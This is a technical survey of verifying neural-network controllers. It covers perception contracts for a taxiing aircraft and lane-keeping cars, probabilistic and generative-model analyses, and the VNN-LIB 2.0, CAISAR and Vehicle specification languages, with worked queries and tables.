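For the crosswind car, ψ covered all sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The state of an aircraft taxiing along a runway can be described by two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading, but a 360 by 200 pixel colour image from a camera on its wing contains 216,000 numbers. If the network must steer right whenever the aircraft is 2 m left of the centre line, the precondition would have to specify every image that the camera could take from there, in any light or weather and with any pattern of skid marks. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, consider it impossible to characterise this set of images formally.

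Verifiers can check a controller on all images that differ from one photograph by a small change to each pixel. This covers some kinds of noise, but not a shadow or a wet runway, which changes many pixels by a lot. The images close to one photograph also do not correspond to any range of camera positions.

In many systems, a perception network estimates the state and a conventional controller acts on the estimate. Let x be the true state, e the environmental conditions, and h(x, e) the estimate that the camera and network together produce. Neither remedy below needs an exact formula for the camera's part of h.

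### Contracts on the perception error

A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions, where R is a set of safe states:

- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in a chosen range of conditions, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: from every x in R, the next state is also in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

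If both correctness and conformance hold, R is an invariant and the system stays safe. Conformance replaces ψ in the composition rule. Existing tools can prove correctness because it involves no images. But conformance depends on the camera, and Astorga and colleagues point out that it can only be tested.

For example, a car must stay within 0.25 m of the centre of a narrow lane. After each frame, the controller moves it towards the centre by half the estimated offset. If the true offset is p and the estimate is p + r, the next offset is

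p − (p + r)/2 = (p − r)/2.

The car stays in its lane if |p| + |r| ≤ 0.5. It can tolerate an error of 0.5 m at the centre and 0.25 m at the edge, so a bound of 0.25 m is enough everywhere.

Astorga and colleagues learn contracts that vary with the state. A learning algorithm proposes a contract that includes all the network's estimates on a set of images whose true states are known, and a verification engine checks correctness. If the check fails, the engine returns a counterexample and the algorithm proposes another contract. They apply the method to an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows.

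Testing against a contract can reveal more than checking whether the vehicle stays safe. A car may stay on a dry road despite a bad estimate that would have sent it off a wet road. If the contract covers wet roads, that estimate fails the test.

### Deriving the contract for a taxiing aircraft

Boeing has developed an experimental taxiing system with a 24-layer perception network called TaxiNet. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and 35 degrees of its direction. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* uses the method described earlier to derive a contract for this system. The method models the controller and aircraft as a finite set of states and works backwards from the unsafe states to find which of the network's estimates could lead to them.

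One of the resulting rules covers an aircraft that is at least 2.7 m right of the centre line and heading further right at an angle of more than about 12 degrees. The rule allows the network to estimate that the aircraft is roughly centred or that it is heading roughly straight, but not both. Every estimate the rule allows makes the controller turn left. An ordinary accuracy score would count some of these estimates as mistakes, although they do no harm here.

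For runtime monitoring, the method produces an assumption about sequences of estimates alone. With 303 possible estimates, the assumption has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and aircraft. Computing the assumption takes 82 seconds. Proving in advance that the camera and network satisfy this assumption is infeasible.

### When perception is right on 99.9% of frames

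Suppose that tests of the lane-keeping car find an error below 0.25 m on 99.9% of independent frames. At 10 frames a second, the car should expect a violation about every 100 seconds. The chance that n frames in a row all meet the bound is 0.999ⁿ:

| Driving time | Frames | Chance that every frame meets the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 99% |
| 1 minute | 600 | 55% |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 0.25% |
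| 1 hour | 36,000 | about 2 in 10¹⁶ |

The system proof is still valid, but it assumes that every frame meets the bound, which is almost certainly false over an hour's driving. After the first bad frame, the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof can therefore support only a probability of safety over a minute or so, rather than an infinite-horizon guarantee. The taxiing study also found that the probability of TaxiNet violating the generated assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

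Better perception helps, but showing that it is reliable enough takes a lot of testing. At 10 frames per second, a 99.9% chance of an hour without violations requires a failure rate of no more than about one in 36 million frames. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 108 million independent frames without a single failure, or 3,000 hours of driving.

A car can stay in its lane after a single violation. If it starts at the centre and the error is 0.4 m, it moves 0.2 m and is still in the lane. A second frame with the same error takes it to 0.3 m from the centre, which is outside the lane. If bad frames are independent, two in a row occur about once every 28 hours.

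But frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same road in the same light. The network is a fixed function, so it will often make nearly the same error again. If bad frames come in bursts of ten, the same 99.9% success rate means a second of bad estimates about every 17 minutes. A test on shuffled images cannot distinguish these bursts from independent errors.

In a control loop, one error can also make later errors more likely, because a bad estimate can steer the vehicle into an unusual position, where the network may be less accurate. TaxiNet identified the correct range of positions in 84% of images taken near the centre line, but in only 36% of images taken from the far right of the taxiway.

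### Putting error rates into the system model

If no realistic bound holds on every frame, the system model can include the errors and their probabilities. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They divided positions into five ranges and headings into three, and ran the network on 11,108 images with known states. Its estimates fell in the correct range for 62% of positions and 70% of headings. They then replaced the camera and network with a table of how often each true range led to each estimate. PRISM, a tool that analyses probabilistic models, calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The size of the table depends on the number of ranges, not on the size of the network.

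The published probabilities show how estimation errors can lead to system failure. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight has a 27% chance of turning right unnecessarily. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. This sequence alone gives about a 1% chance of failure within two decisions. The figure is weak evidence about the real aircraft because the aircraft model is crude. In the model, a single turn can move the aircraft into a different range of both position and heading.

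Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes independently drawn test images and conditions that do not change over time. The model also draws a new estimate at every step based only on the current state, so it cannot represent glare that causes the same error for several seconds. The team also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the tool could not go beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours.

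Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each estimated probability with an interval and calculate the worst case. They guarantee with confidence 1 − α that the intervals contain the true probabilities, in which case a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. If the system moves to a new environment, they collect more data and calculate how likely the new error rates are to fall within the old intervals. They demonstrate this on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley and uses a network to estimate its position from images.

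This handles changed conditions better than assuming that nothing changes, but the model still draws new environmental conditions independently at each step. Peper and colleagues also recommend using the median over all states as the confidence figure for the whole system, so nearly half the states could fit the new environment worse than that figure implies.

Another option is to narrow the conditions in which the system may operate. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) study an aircraft that lands using a camera and must stay within 3.6 m of a planned path over the last 2.3 km. Their algorithm learns a contract from images and tries to prove that the aircraft converges to the path. If the proof fails, the algorithm shrinks the permitted range of lighting or weather and tries again. It found suitable ranges for both simulated and Google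 Earth images.

The stability theorem requires conformance in every state and every permitted condition, whereas the algorithm estimates how often it holds on average. By the formula used, about 3.5 million samples are needed to show with 99.9% confidence that the true average is within 0.1 percentage points of the measured rate. Even then, all the failures could occur in the last few metres before touchdown.

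A running system also needs a way to detect when conditions leave the permitted range. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that other software does not treat a doubtful estimate as fact.

A contract can also help correct estimates while the system runs. The software can use the contract in reverse to find every state x that could have produced the current estimate. Miao and colleagues had the controller act on the riskiest of these states. In simulated cruise control, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and increased completion times by 2.8% on average. They had learned the reverse mapping from data, and they attribute the other 12 violations to cases where it left out the true state.

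### Replacing the camera with an image generator

The second remedy trains another network to produce images, which gives the verifier a formula for the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is visible. It produces 8-by-16-pixel images.

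Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing tools can analyse it like any other controller. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, then reduced it to four layers of 256 ReLUs so that a verifier could handle it. They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and used reachability analysis to compute where the aircraft could go. They report that, for headings within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft comes close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some states in which the aircraft was near the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

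This guarantee covers every image the generator can produce. The tool may report false alarms if the generator produces unrealistic images, and the proof may miss real failures if the generator omits realistic ones. One of the generators that Katz, Corso and colleagues trained left out large parts of the centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it could succeed and still not apply to much of the runway. To detect such gaps, they measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. This measure cannot reveal conditions missing from the training data, such as rain or night.

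*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds the mapping from states to images out of geometric transformations that a tool can bound, instead of using a learned generator. But Katz, Corso and colleagues note that an exact geometric mapping often does not exist for complicated real scenes.

The largest recent case study is an emergency-braking system that receives a 32-by-32-pixel image 20 times a second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a grayscale version with an existing GAN and a colour version with a new generator of 29,000 parameters. In the colour version, a perception network with 98,000 parameters estimates the distance to the obstacle, and a controller with layers of 400 and 300 ReLUs sets the brakes.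 The starting states cover distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, and are divided into 10,000 cells. Each run lasts up to 11.9 seconds.

| Version and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with an unsafe run | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method and generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

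Most of the unsafe cells would probably be unsafe with any controller. The model's maximum deceleration is 7.93 m/s², so no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the tool had not yet analysed.

The new generator's extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, and each input has a fixed range. The verifier allows any values in those ranges at every step. The proof therefore covers both lighting that stays constant during a run and lighting that changes with every frame, and it does not assume that errors are independent.

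The guarantee still applies only to the generator, which Akinwande and colleagues trained on simulated images. No formal result connects the generator to a real camera. They also replaced the benchmark's original type of perception network with one that is easier to verify. With about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the tool verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original type and size. The replacement's average distance error was 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the other network.

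## Formats for stating queries about networks

To check a network property ψ, a verifier needs ψ in a format it can read. Until 2020 each verifier had its own format, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Most verifiers now accept the same pair of files. One lists the network's operations, connections and weights in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general format for moving trained networks between programs. The other holds the constraints in VNN-LIB, a small language based on SMT-LIB, the standard input language of general constraint solvers.

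### A query about the braking car

The braking car's ψ requires the network to answer "brake" whenever the obstacle is within 10 m. Suppose the network scores both answers, the car follows the higher score, and the software divides distances by 200 before passing them to the network. In VNN-LIB 1.0 the constraints are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.05))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

Names starting with X are the network's inputs, and names starting with Y are its outputs. Here Y_0 is the score for "brake" and Y_1 the score for "carry on". The last line states the opposite of what the engineer wants because the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies every line. The verifier returns "sat" if it finds one and "unsat" if it proves that ψ holds.

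As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the user has to negate the property by hand. A mistake in this step can produce a false proof. If the engineer forgets the negation and writes Y_0 > Y_1, the verifier searches for a distance at which the network brakes. For a network that never brakes, it finds none and returns "unsat", which the engineer takes as proof of safety.

Negation also turns "and" into "or". The crosswind car's command must be above one limit and below another, so a bad command is too low or too high. If an engineer joins these two conditions with "and" in the query, no command can satisfy both, so every network passes.

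### Defects of VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. This matters in a larger proof because the part about the system assumes a particular ψ, and the verifier may have checked a slightly different one.

A query could cover only one network, with one input and one output. But VerticalCAS has nine networks, and some properties compare two runs of the same network, such as the property that a car always brakes at least as hard when the obstacle is closer.

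Users worked around such limits by editing the network. In one competition benchmark, an aircraft-taxiing controller's output must stay close to a linear function of its inputs, as in the crosswind car's ψ. The format could not express this relation, so the benchmark's developers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer. Another benchmark, about power grids, builds the sines and cosines of its safety constraints into the network.

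Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to the similar practice of merging several networks into one file, because the verified file is then not the one that runs on the device, and someone has to argue separately that the two agree. Merging also prevents a verifier from reusing results from one copy of a network when it analyses another.

Version 1.0 had no numeric types either, so a query could not specify whether to use real or floating-point arithmetic. Two verifiers could give different but correct answers to the same file, one for the idealised network and the other for the network with rounding. Anyone who relies on an "unsat" result in a system proof needs to know which network it applies to.

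The format also lacked a formal semantics, as does ONNX. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a common image-processing step, only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other operators, it refers readers to software libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch.

Finally, queries grew with the number of inputs. Robustness, the property that small changes to an input x̂ have only a small effect on the output, takes one line of mathematics:

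for all x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

VNN-LIB has no arrays or reusable definitions, so a query must state a lower and an upper bound for every input separately. Cordeiro and colleagues needed a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for an image classifier with 792 inputs. The repetition hardly matters for a controller with five sensor readings, but the taxiing aircraft's camera image consists of 216,000 numbers, so the query would contain 432,000 bounds and cover only inputs close to one image. No engineer could check by eye that such a file matches the ψ in the system proof.

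### Declaring networks in VNN-LIB 2.0

Roy and colleagues published the foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026. A query now begins with a version number and declares its networks before it constrains them. Apart from the version line, this is the complete query for the crosswind car:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input s float32 [2])
  (declare-output c float32 [1]))

(assert (<= -3.25 s[0]))
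(assert (<= s[0] 3.25))
(assert (<= -3.25 s[1]))
(assert (<= s[1] 3.25))
(assert (or
  (>= (+ c[0] (* 2.0 s[0]) (- s[1])) 1.25)
  (<= (+ c[0] (* 2.0 s[0]) (- s[1])) -1.25)))
```

The network takes two 32-bit floating-point numbers, the current reading s[0] and the previous reading s[1], and returns a third. The last assertion describes a command that is too high or too low by at least 1.25.

The declaration gives only the network's interface. The user supplies the ONNX file when running the verifier, and the names in the two files need not match. The declared network therefore corresponds to f in the composition rule. The query states ψ(f), and the ONNX file supplies N. Engineers can retrain or re-export the network without editing the query.

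A network may have several inputs and outputs, which the verifier matches to those in the ONNX file by order. If distance and speed are separate inputs with the same type and shape, and someone exports them in the opposite order, the type checker cannot detect the mistake.

A query may also declare several networks. The marker `equal-to` means that two declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so a user can compare two runs of one network. The marker `isomorphic-to` means that two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, for example before and after retraining. Suppose the old crosswind network stays within 1.1 of the ideal command, and the verifier proves that the new network's output always differs from the old one's by less than 0.15. The new network then stays within 1.25 and satisfies ψ. With either marker, the verifier can reuse its deductions about one network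 for the other, which Roy and colleagues say makes it drastically more efficient.

With `declare-hidden`, a query can constrain a value inside the network. For example, if a network computes a distance estimate while turning a camera image into a braking command, the query can refer to that estimate. This makes the query less portable, because it must use the internal value's name in the ONNX file, and that name may change when someone exports the network again.

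### Floating-point and real-valued queries

The declared type determines the arithmetic. Under `float32`, the verifier must account for rounding both in the network and in the sums inside the assertions. Many verifiers cannot do this, so Roy and colleagues added a type called `real` to avoid excluding them. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout. The verifier can then ignore rounding, but its answer may be wrong for the network as it runs.

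Neither type fits the crosswind car perfectly. A `real` query matches the exact arithmetic of the system proof, but the network on the device rounds its results. A `float32` query describes the device better, but it bounds the rounded sum, and the system proof requires a bound on the exact sum. The difference is only around a millionth, and an engineer could allow for it by verifying a tolerance slightly below 1.25, but the proof would have to include that step.

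A query cannot compare values of different types. For example, it cannot directly compare the output of a `float32` network with that of a compressed version that returns 8-bit integers.

### Network theories and the meaning of a query

A formal semantics for VNN-LIB has to take account of ONNX, which has no formal semantics of its own and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues dealt with this by defining a network theory, a list of what a model format must provide before a query has a meaning:

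- the numeric types, and the set of values that each one contains
- the types and shapes of a model's inputs and outputs, and a way to refer to values inside the model
- the mathematical function that the model computes for each of those values
- the results of comparisons and basic arithmetic.

The rules of VNN-LIB refer only to this list. Each version of the ONNX operator set can have its own network theory, and if a new version adds a number format, only the theory has to change. The verifier reads the version from the ONNX file. For `real` queries, Roy and colleagues take an existing theory, replace its numeric types with the real numbers and interpret each model as a real-valued function. The other rules stay the same.

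Given a theory, the semantics is short. Let M be the models that the user supplies and X a choice of values for all the declared inputs. Running the models on X gives the outputs and any hidden values, which determine whether each assertion is true. The query then means:

there is an X for which every assertion is true.

For the crosswind query, "unsat" means that no pair of readings within ±3.25 leads to a command that is off by 1.25 or more. This is ψ(N), the statement the system proof requires.

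Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in the theorem prover Agda, which checks that the syntax, types and semantics fit together. Others can build on this version to prove that a compiler or verifier handles queries correctly. Roy and colleagues provide a parser and type checker for everyday use in a separate C++ library.

The semantics is only as precise as the network theory behind it, and ONNX still relies on informal documentation to define the function that a model computes. A working group formed in 2024 is developing the ONNX Safety-Related Profile, which is meant to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues described the work as embryonic in early 2025, and Roy and colleagues report that as of 2026 the group had not announced a release date.

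### Verifiers that accept version 2.0

The verification competition in July 2026 was the first large test of the new format. Every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and tools could fall back on version 1.0 when a query used a feature they did not support, so a good score there does not prove support for version 2.0. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. The table shows how many of the 50 queries in each benchmark the tools solved, and a dash means the tool has no recorded result.

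| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV | CORA | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear cruise control | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 | – | 39 |
| ACAS Xu, isomorphic networks | 50 | 38 | 40 | – | 32 | – |
| ACAS Xu, monotonicity | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | – |
| Network with several kinds of input | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

The other seven tools have no results on these benchmarks. Marabou, which verified the crosswind network, did not compete. Every solved query in the last two benchmarks had a counterexample, so the tools showed they could read the new constructs and find violations but proved no properties. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

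In the cruise-control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. For at least one query, therefore, one tool reported a proof and another a counterexample, yet none of the three lost points. This is probably because of a rounding rule under which the organisers accept a counterexample whose outputs fall short of a real violation by up to 0.0001, but do not count it as evidence against another tool's proof. A system proof has no such tolerance, so engineers should be wary of results this close to the limit.

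In May 2026, Daggitt and colleagues reported that existing nonlinear verifiers did not yet accept VNN-LIB 2.0, referring to N³V, the tool that implements Mosaic. Vehicle can express nonlinear properties but needs a verifier that reads the standard, so they did not attempt the reachability competition's benchmarks. By July, however, five tools had solved at least some nonlinear queries in the new format, although N³V did not take part.

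Verifiers do not have to support the whole language. The standard includes a common set of commands that other programs can use to check what a verifier accepts, such as whether it handles only one network at a time.

### Limits of version 2.0

Assertions in VNN-LIB 2.0 contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"). Users can only ask whether some input satisfies the assertions, so they still have to negate ψ by hand. They also cannot ask whether there is a distance within which the network always brakes, and have to choose a distance and ask about that one.

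The arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication. This is enough to express the braking condition v² ≤ 2bd, but not the exponentials in the drug-dosing device. The engineer still has to replace those with constants. A variable can now stand for a whole image, but each assertion has to name individual elements, so queries about images are still long.

A query has no units, so version 2.0 does not close the embedding gap between metres and the network's scaled inputs.

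The language also has no notion of a plant or of time, though users can write out a few control periods by hand. The cart from the section on reachability starts between 1 m and 2 m from its target, and each period changes its position from x to x + 0.5u. This query asks whether it can be more than 0.5 m past the target after two periods:

```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input x0 real [1])
  (declare-output u0 real [1]))
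(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input x1 real [1])
  (declare-output u1 real [1]))

(assert (>= x0[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= x0[0] 2.0))
(assert (== x1[0] (+ x0[0] (* 0.5 u0[0]))))
(assert (< (+ x1[0] (* 0.5 u1[0])) -0.5))
```

The correct answer is "unsat", because the cart halves its distance in each period. But each additional period requires another copy of the network, and no finite number of copies covers all future time. Most plants also follow differential equations that the user cannot reduce exactly to sums and products. The user therefore has to write the system half of the proof in another language.

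### CAISAR

Few people want to write thousands of such lines by hand, so researchers have built higher-level languages that generate them. One is CAISAR, which extends WhyML, an established language for specifying and verifying ordinary programs. CAISAR adds vectors, networks and datasets to WhyML's types, modules and reusable definitions.

When nobody can describe the relevant inputs with a formula, as with camera images, engineers usually require good behaviour in a small region around each example in a dataset, which may contain millions. VNN-LIB cannot refer to a dataset, so users have to generate a separate query for each example. One competition benchmark, which checks sentence classifiers, has 1,054 specification files for essentially one property. In CAISAR, the user defines robustness once, names the network file and the data file, and applies the definition to every example.

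CAISAR translates a specification into queries for many different verifiers and can run several of them on the same problem. A specification can involve more than one network. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of CAISAR and of its main rival, Vehicle, consider CAISAR's type system a weakness because it does not record the size of a vector. If someone passes four readings to a network that expects five, CAISAR may not detect the error until the specification runs.

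According to Daggitt and colleagues, CAISAR's main limitation for controllers is that it cannot export a specification to a theorem prover. An engineer who verifies a network with CAISAR and the rest of the system in Rocq has to write ψ again in Rocq, and no tool checks that the two versions agree.

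## Writing one specification for training and verification: the Vehicle language

Training needs the network's specification as a loss function, verification needs it as a verifier query, and the system proof needs it as a statement in a theorem prover. Engineers usually write all three by hand, and Daggitt and colleagues point out that only informal judgement then connects them. Their language, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the specification once, in physical units, and its compiler translates it into all three forms. The compiler must therefore convert between physical units and the scaled numbers that the network receives.

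### The embedding gap

The proof about the crosswind car treated the controller as a function of sensor readings in metres. Networks learn best from inputs in a small fixed range, so the software usually converts each reading before the network sees it, and it may convert the output too. Let e be the input conversion and u the output conversion. The controller is then u ∘ N ∘ e, which means applying e first, then the network N, then u. In the 2025 version of the example,

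e(p) = (p + 4) / 8,

which maps positions between −4 m and 4 m to numbers between 0 and 1. The output conversion u changes nothing.

The crosswind condition |c(s', s) + 2s' − s| < 1.25 served as ψ while the network read metres directly. With a conversion in between, it describes the whole controller, so it needs its own symbol, χ. The symbol ψ now stands for a property of N alone, over scaled inputs. If S is the conventional software apart from the conversions, the safety proof consists of three lemmas:

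- The network lemma: ψ(N).
- The conversion lemma: for every function g, ψ(g) ⇒ χ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
- The system lemma: for every function h, χ(h) ⇒ Φ(W(S(h))).

Together they give Φ(W(S(u ∘ N ∘ e))). A network verifier can prove the network lemma, and a person using a theorem prover can prove the system lemma, but neither tool suits the conversion lemma.

Network verifiers work with lists of real numbers, whereas a conversion is ordinary code that may branch or handle discrete values. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the software encodes as 0 or 1. With the exact constraint, x = 0 or x = 1, the verifier has to consider separate cases, which takes much more computation as the number of possible values grows. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead, but the verifier may then report a counterexample at x = 0.97, which corresponds to neither yes nor no.

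A theorem prover can reason about such code, but someone would first have to write ψ in the prover by hand. The length of ψ grows with the number of network inputs, which can reach tens of thousands, and its numbers have no physical meaning that a reader could check. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this lack of a practical way to prove the conversion lemma.

The user writes χ, e and u, and the Vehicle compiler calculates a ψ that N satisfies exactly when u ∘ N ∘ e satisfies χ. If the compiler is correct, nobody has to prove the conversion lemma separately for each system.

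### The crosswind specification

This specification states the same property as the one that Daggitt and colleagues published in 2025, with different names and a slightly different layout:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
current = 0
previous = 1

type Command = Tensor Real [1]
change = 0

@network
controller : Readings -> Command

normalise : Readings -> Readings
normalise r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

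inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

deviation : Readings -> Real
deviation r =
  controller (normalise r) ! change + 2 * (r ! current) - (r ! previous)

closeToIdeal : Readings -> Bool
closeToIdeal r = -1.25 < deviation r < 1.25

@property
staysClose : Bool
staysClose = forall r . inRange r => closeToIdeal r
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. `Tensor Real [2]` is the type of lists of two real numbers. The names `current` and `previous` stand for positions 0 and 1 in the input, and `change` stands for the only position in the output, which holds the change in velocity.

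The `@network` declaration introduces a function called `controller` and gives its type. The weights stay in an ONNX file, which the user supplies when running the compiler.

The function `normalise` is the conversion e. The expression `r ! i` selects element i of r, and `foreach` builds a new tensor by doing the same calculation for every i. The specification has no function for u because u changes nothing.

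`inRange` limits both readings to 3.25 m either side of the centre line. `deviation` calculates how far the network's command is from the ideal one, and `closeToIdeal` requires the difference to be less than 1.25. The network receives the scaled readings, but the rest of the formula uses the original ones, so 3.25 and 1.25 have the same meaning here as in the system proof. `@property` marks the statement to verify, which is that `closeToIdeal` is true for every r for which `inRange` is true.

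A tensor's type includes its size, so the compiler rejects `r ! 2` in this specification and any call that gives `controller` three readings. It also checks the network's declared type against the ONNX file. But the types don't record units or what each element means. An engineer who swaps the indices of `current` and `previous` gets no error, because 0 and 1 are both valid positions.

Two more declarations bring in outside values. `@dataset` loads a data file, such as a set of images around which a classifier must be robust. `@parameter` introduces a value that the user supplies at compile time. The drug-dosing specification has parameters for the patient's blood volume and for the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, so one file can serve many patients, though the verifier has to run again for each set of values. The specification also checks that both rates are positive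 and differ from each other, but these checks do not catch every mistake. In the 2026 paper by Daggitt and colleagues, the printed command sets the absorption rate to 3.5 and the elimination rate to 4.5, while the exported file swaps the two values, and both versions pass the checks.

### From metres to two queries

The compiler first replaces each name with its definition and simplifies the result. Programming-language researchers call this step normalisation too, although it has nothing to do with scaling inputs. With p₀ for the current reading and p₁ for the previous one, it leaves a single statement: for all p₀ and p₁ between −3.25 and 3.25,

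−1.25 < N((p₀ + 4)/8, (p₁ + 4)/8) + 2p₀ − p₁ < 1.25.

The compiler then negates this statement. A counterexample is a pair of readings in the permitted range for which the middle expression is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses, accepts only a list of constraints that must all hold, so each alternative becomes a separate query. The user never has to negate anything by hand, which avoids the errors with "and" and "or" described in the section on query formats.

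The queries can mention only the network's own inputs and outputs, which Marabou calls x₀, x₁ and y₀. The compiler therefore has to remove p₀ and p₁. Since x₀ = (p₀ + 4)/8, it follows that p₀ = 8x₀ − 4, and likewise p₁ = 8x₁ − 4. A reading of 3.25 m becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625, and a reading of −3.25 m becomes 0.75/8 = 0.09375. The middle expression becomes

y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4.

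Adding 4 to each limit gives the two queries. Both ask Marabou for inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. In the query for commands that are too low, the inputs and the resulting output must also satisfy

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75,

and in the query for commands that are too high,

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25.

If Marabou finds no solution to either query, ψ(N) holds.

In the example from the section on the crosswind car, the current reading of 1.8 m and the previous reading of 1.2 m become x₀ = 0.725 and x₁ = 0.65. The network's command is −2, so 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ equals 4.4. This is between 2.75 and 5.25, so neither query has a solution at this input. When Marabou does find a solution, Vehicle converts it back into a counterexample in metres for the engineer.

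Suppose the team now retrains the network with positions scaled from ±5 m instead of ±4 m. Nearly every number in the queries changes:

| | Scaled from ±4 m | Scaled from ±5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of −3.25 m | 0.09375 | 0.175 |
| Reading of 3.25 m | 0.90625 | 0.825 |
| Command too low | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 | 20x₀ − 10x₁ + y₀ ≤ 3.75 |
| Command too high | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25 | 20x₀ − 10x₁ + y₀ ≥ 6.25 |

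In Vehicle the engineer edits one line, `normalise`, and compiles again.

The engineer still has to remember to include that line. Vehicle's proof covers the conversion in the specification, but the car runs the one in its own software, and the two can become inconsistent. One way to reduce this risk is to build the scaling into the network as an extra layer, as in the spacecraft docking benchmark, so that the ONNX file contains the conversion.

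### Removing the problem-space variables

The crosswind conversion was easy to undo because each network input depended on one reading. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give an example in which the network receives the sum and the difference of two quantities:

x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.

The compiler has to solve both equations together, which gives a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations, does this for any number of variables.

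Equations do not always determine every variable. Suppose the specification described the car's true position p, between −3 and 3, and a sensor error r, between −0.25 and 0.25, with the network reading p + r. There is only one equation for the two unknowns, p + r = 8x₀ − 4. Replacing r with 8x₀ − 4 − p leaves p with two lower bounds, −3 and 8x₀ − 4.25, and two upper bounds, 3 and 8x₀ − 3.75. A suitable p exists exactly when every lower bound is no greater than every upper bound. Two of the four comparisons are always true. The other two are

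−3 ≤ 8x₀ − 3.75 and 8x₀ − 4.25 ≤ 3,

which simplify to 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625, the same bounds as before. This method is Fourier-Motzkin elimination. It can be expensive, because a variable with ten lower and ten upper bounds produces a hundred comparisons.

Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Vehicle uses both methods. The general algorithm in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications* solves only equations and stops with an error if no equation determines a variable. The specification with p and r would fail under that algorithm, and the engineer would have to restate it in terms of readings.

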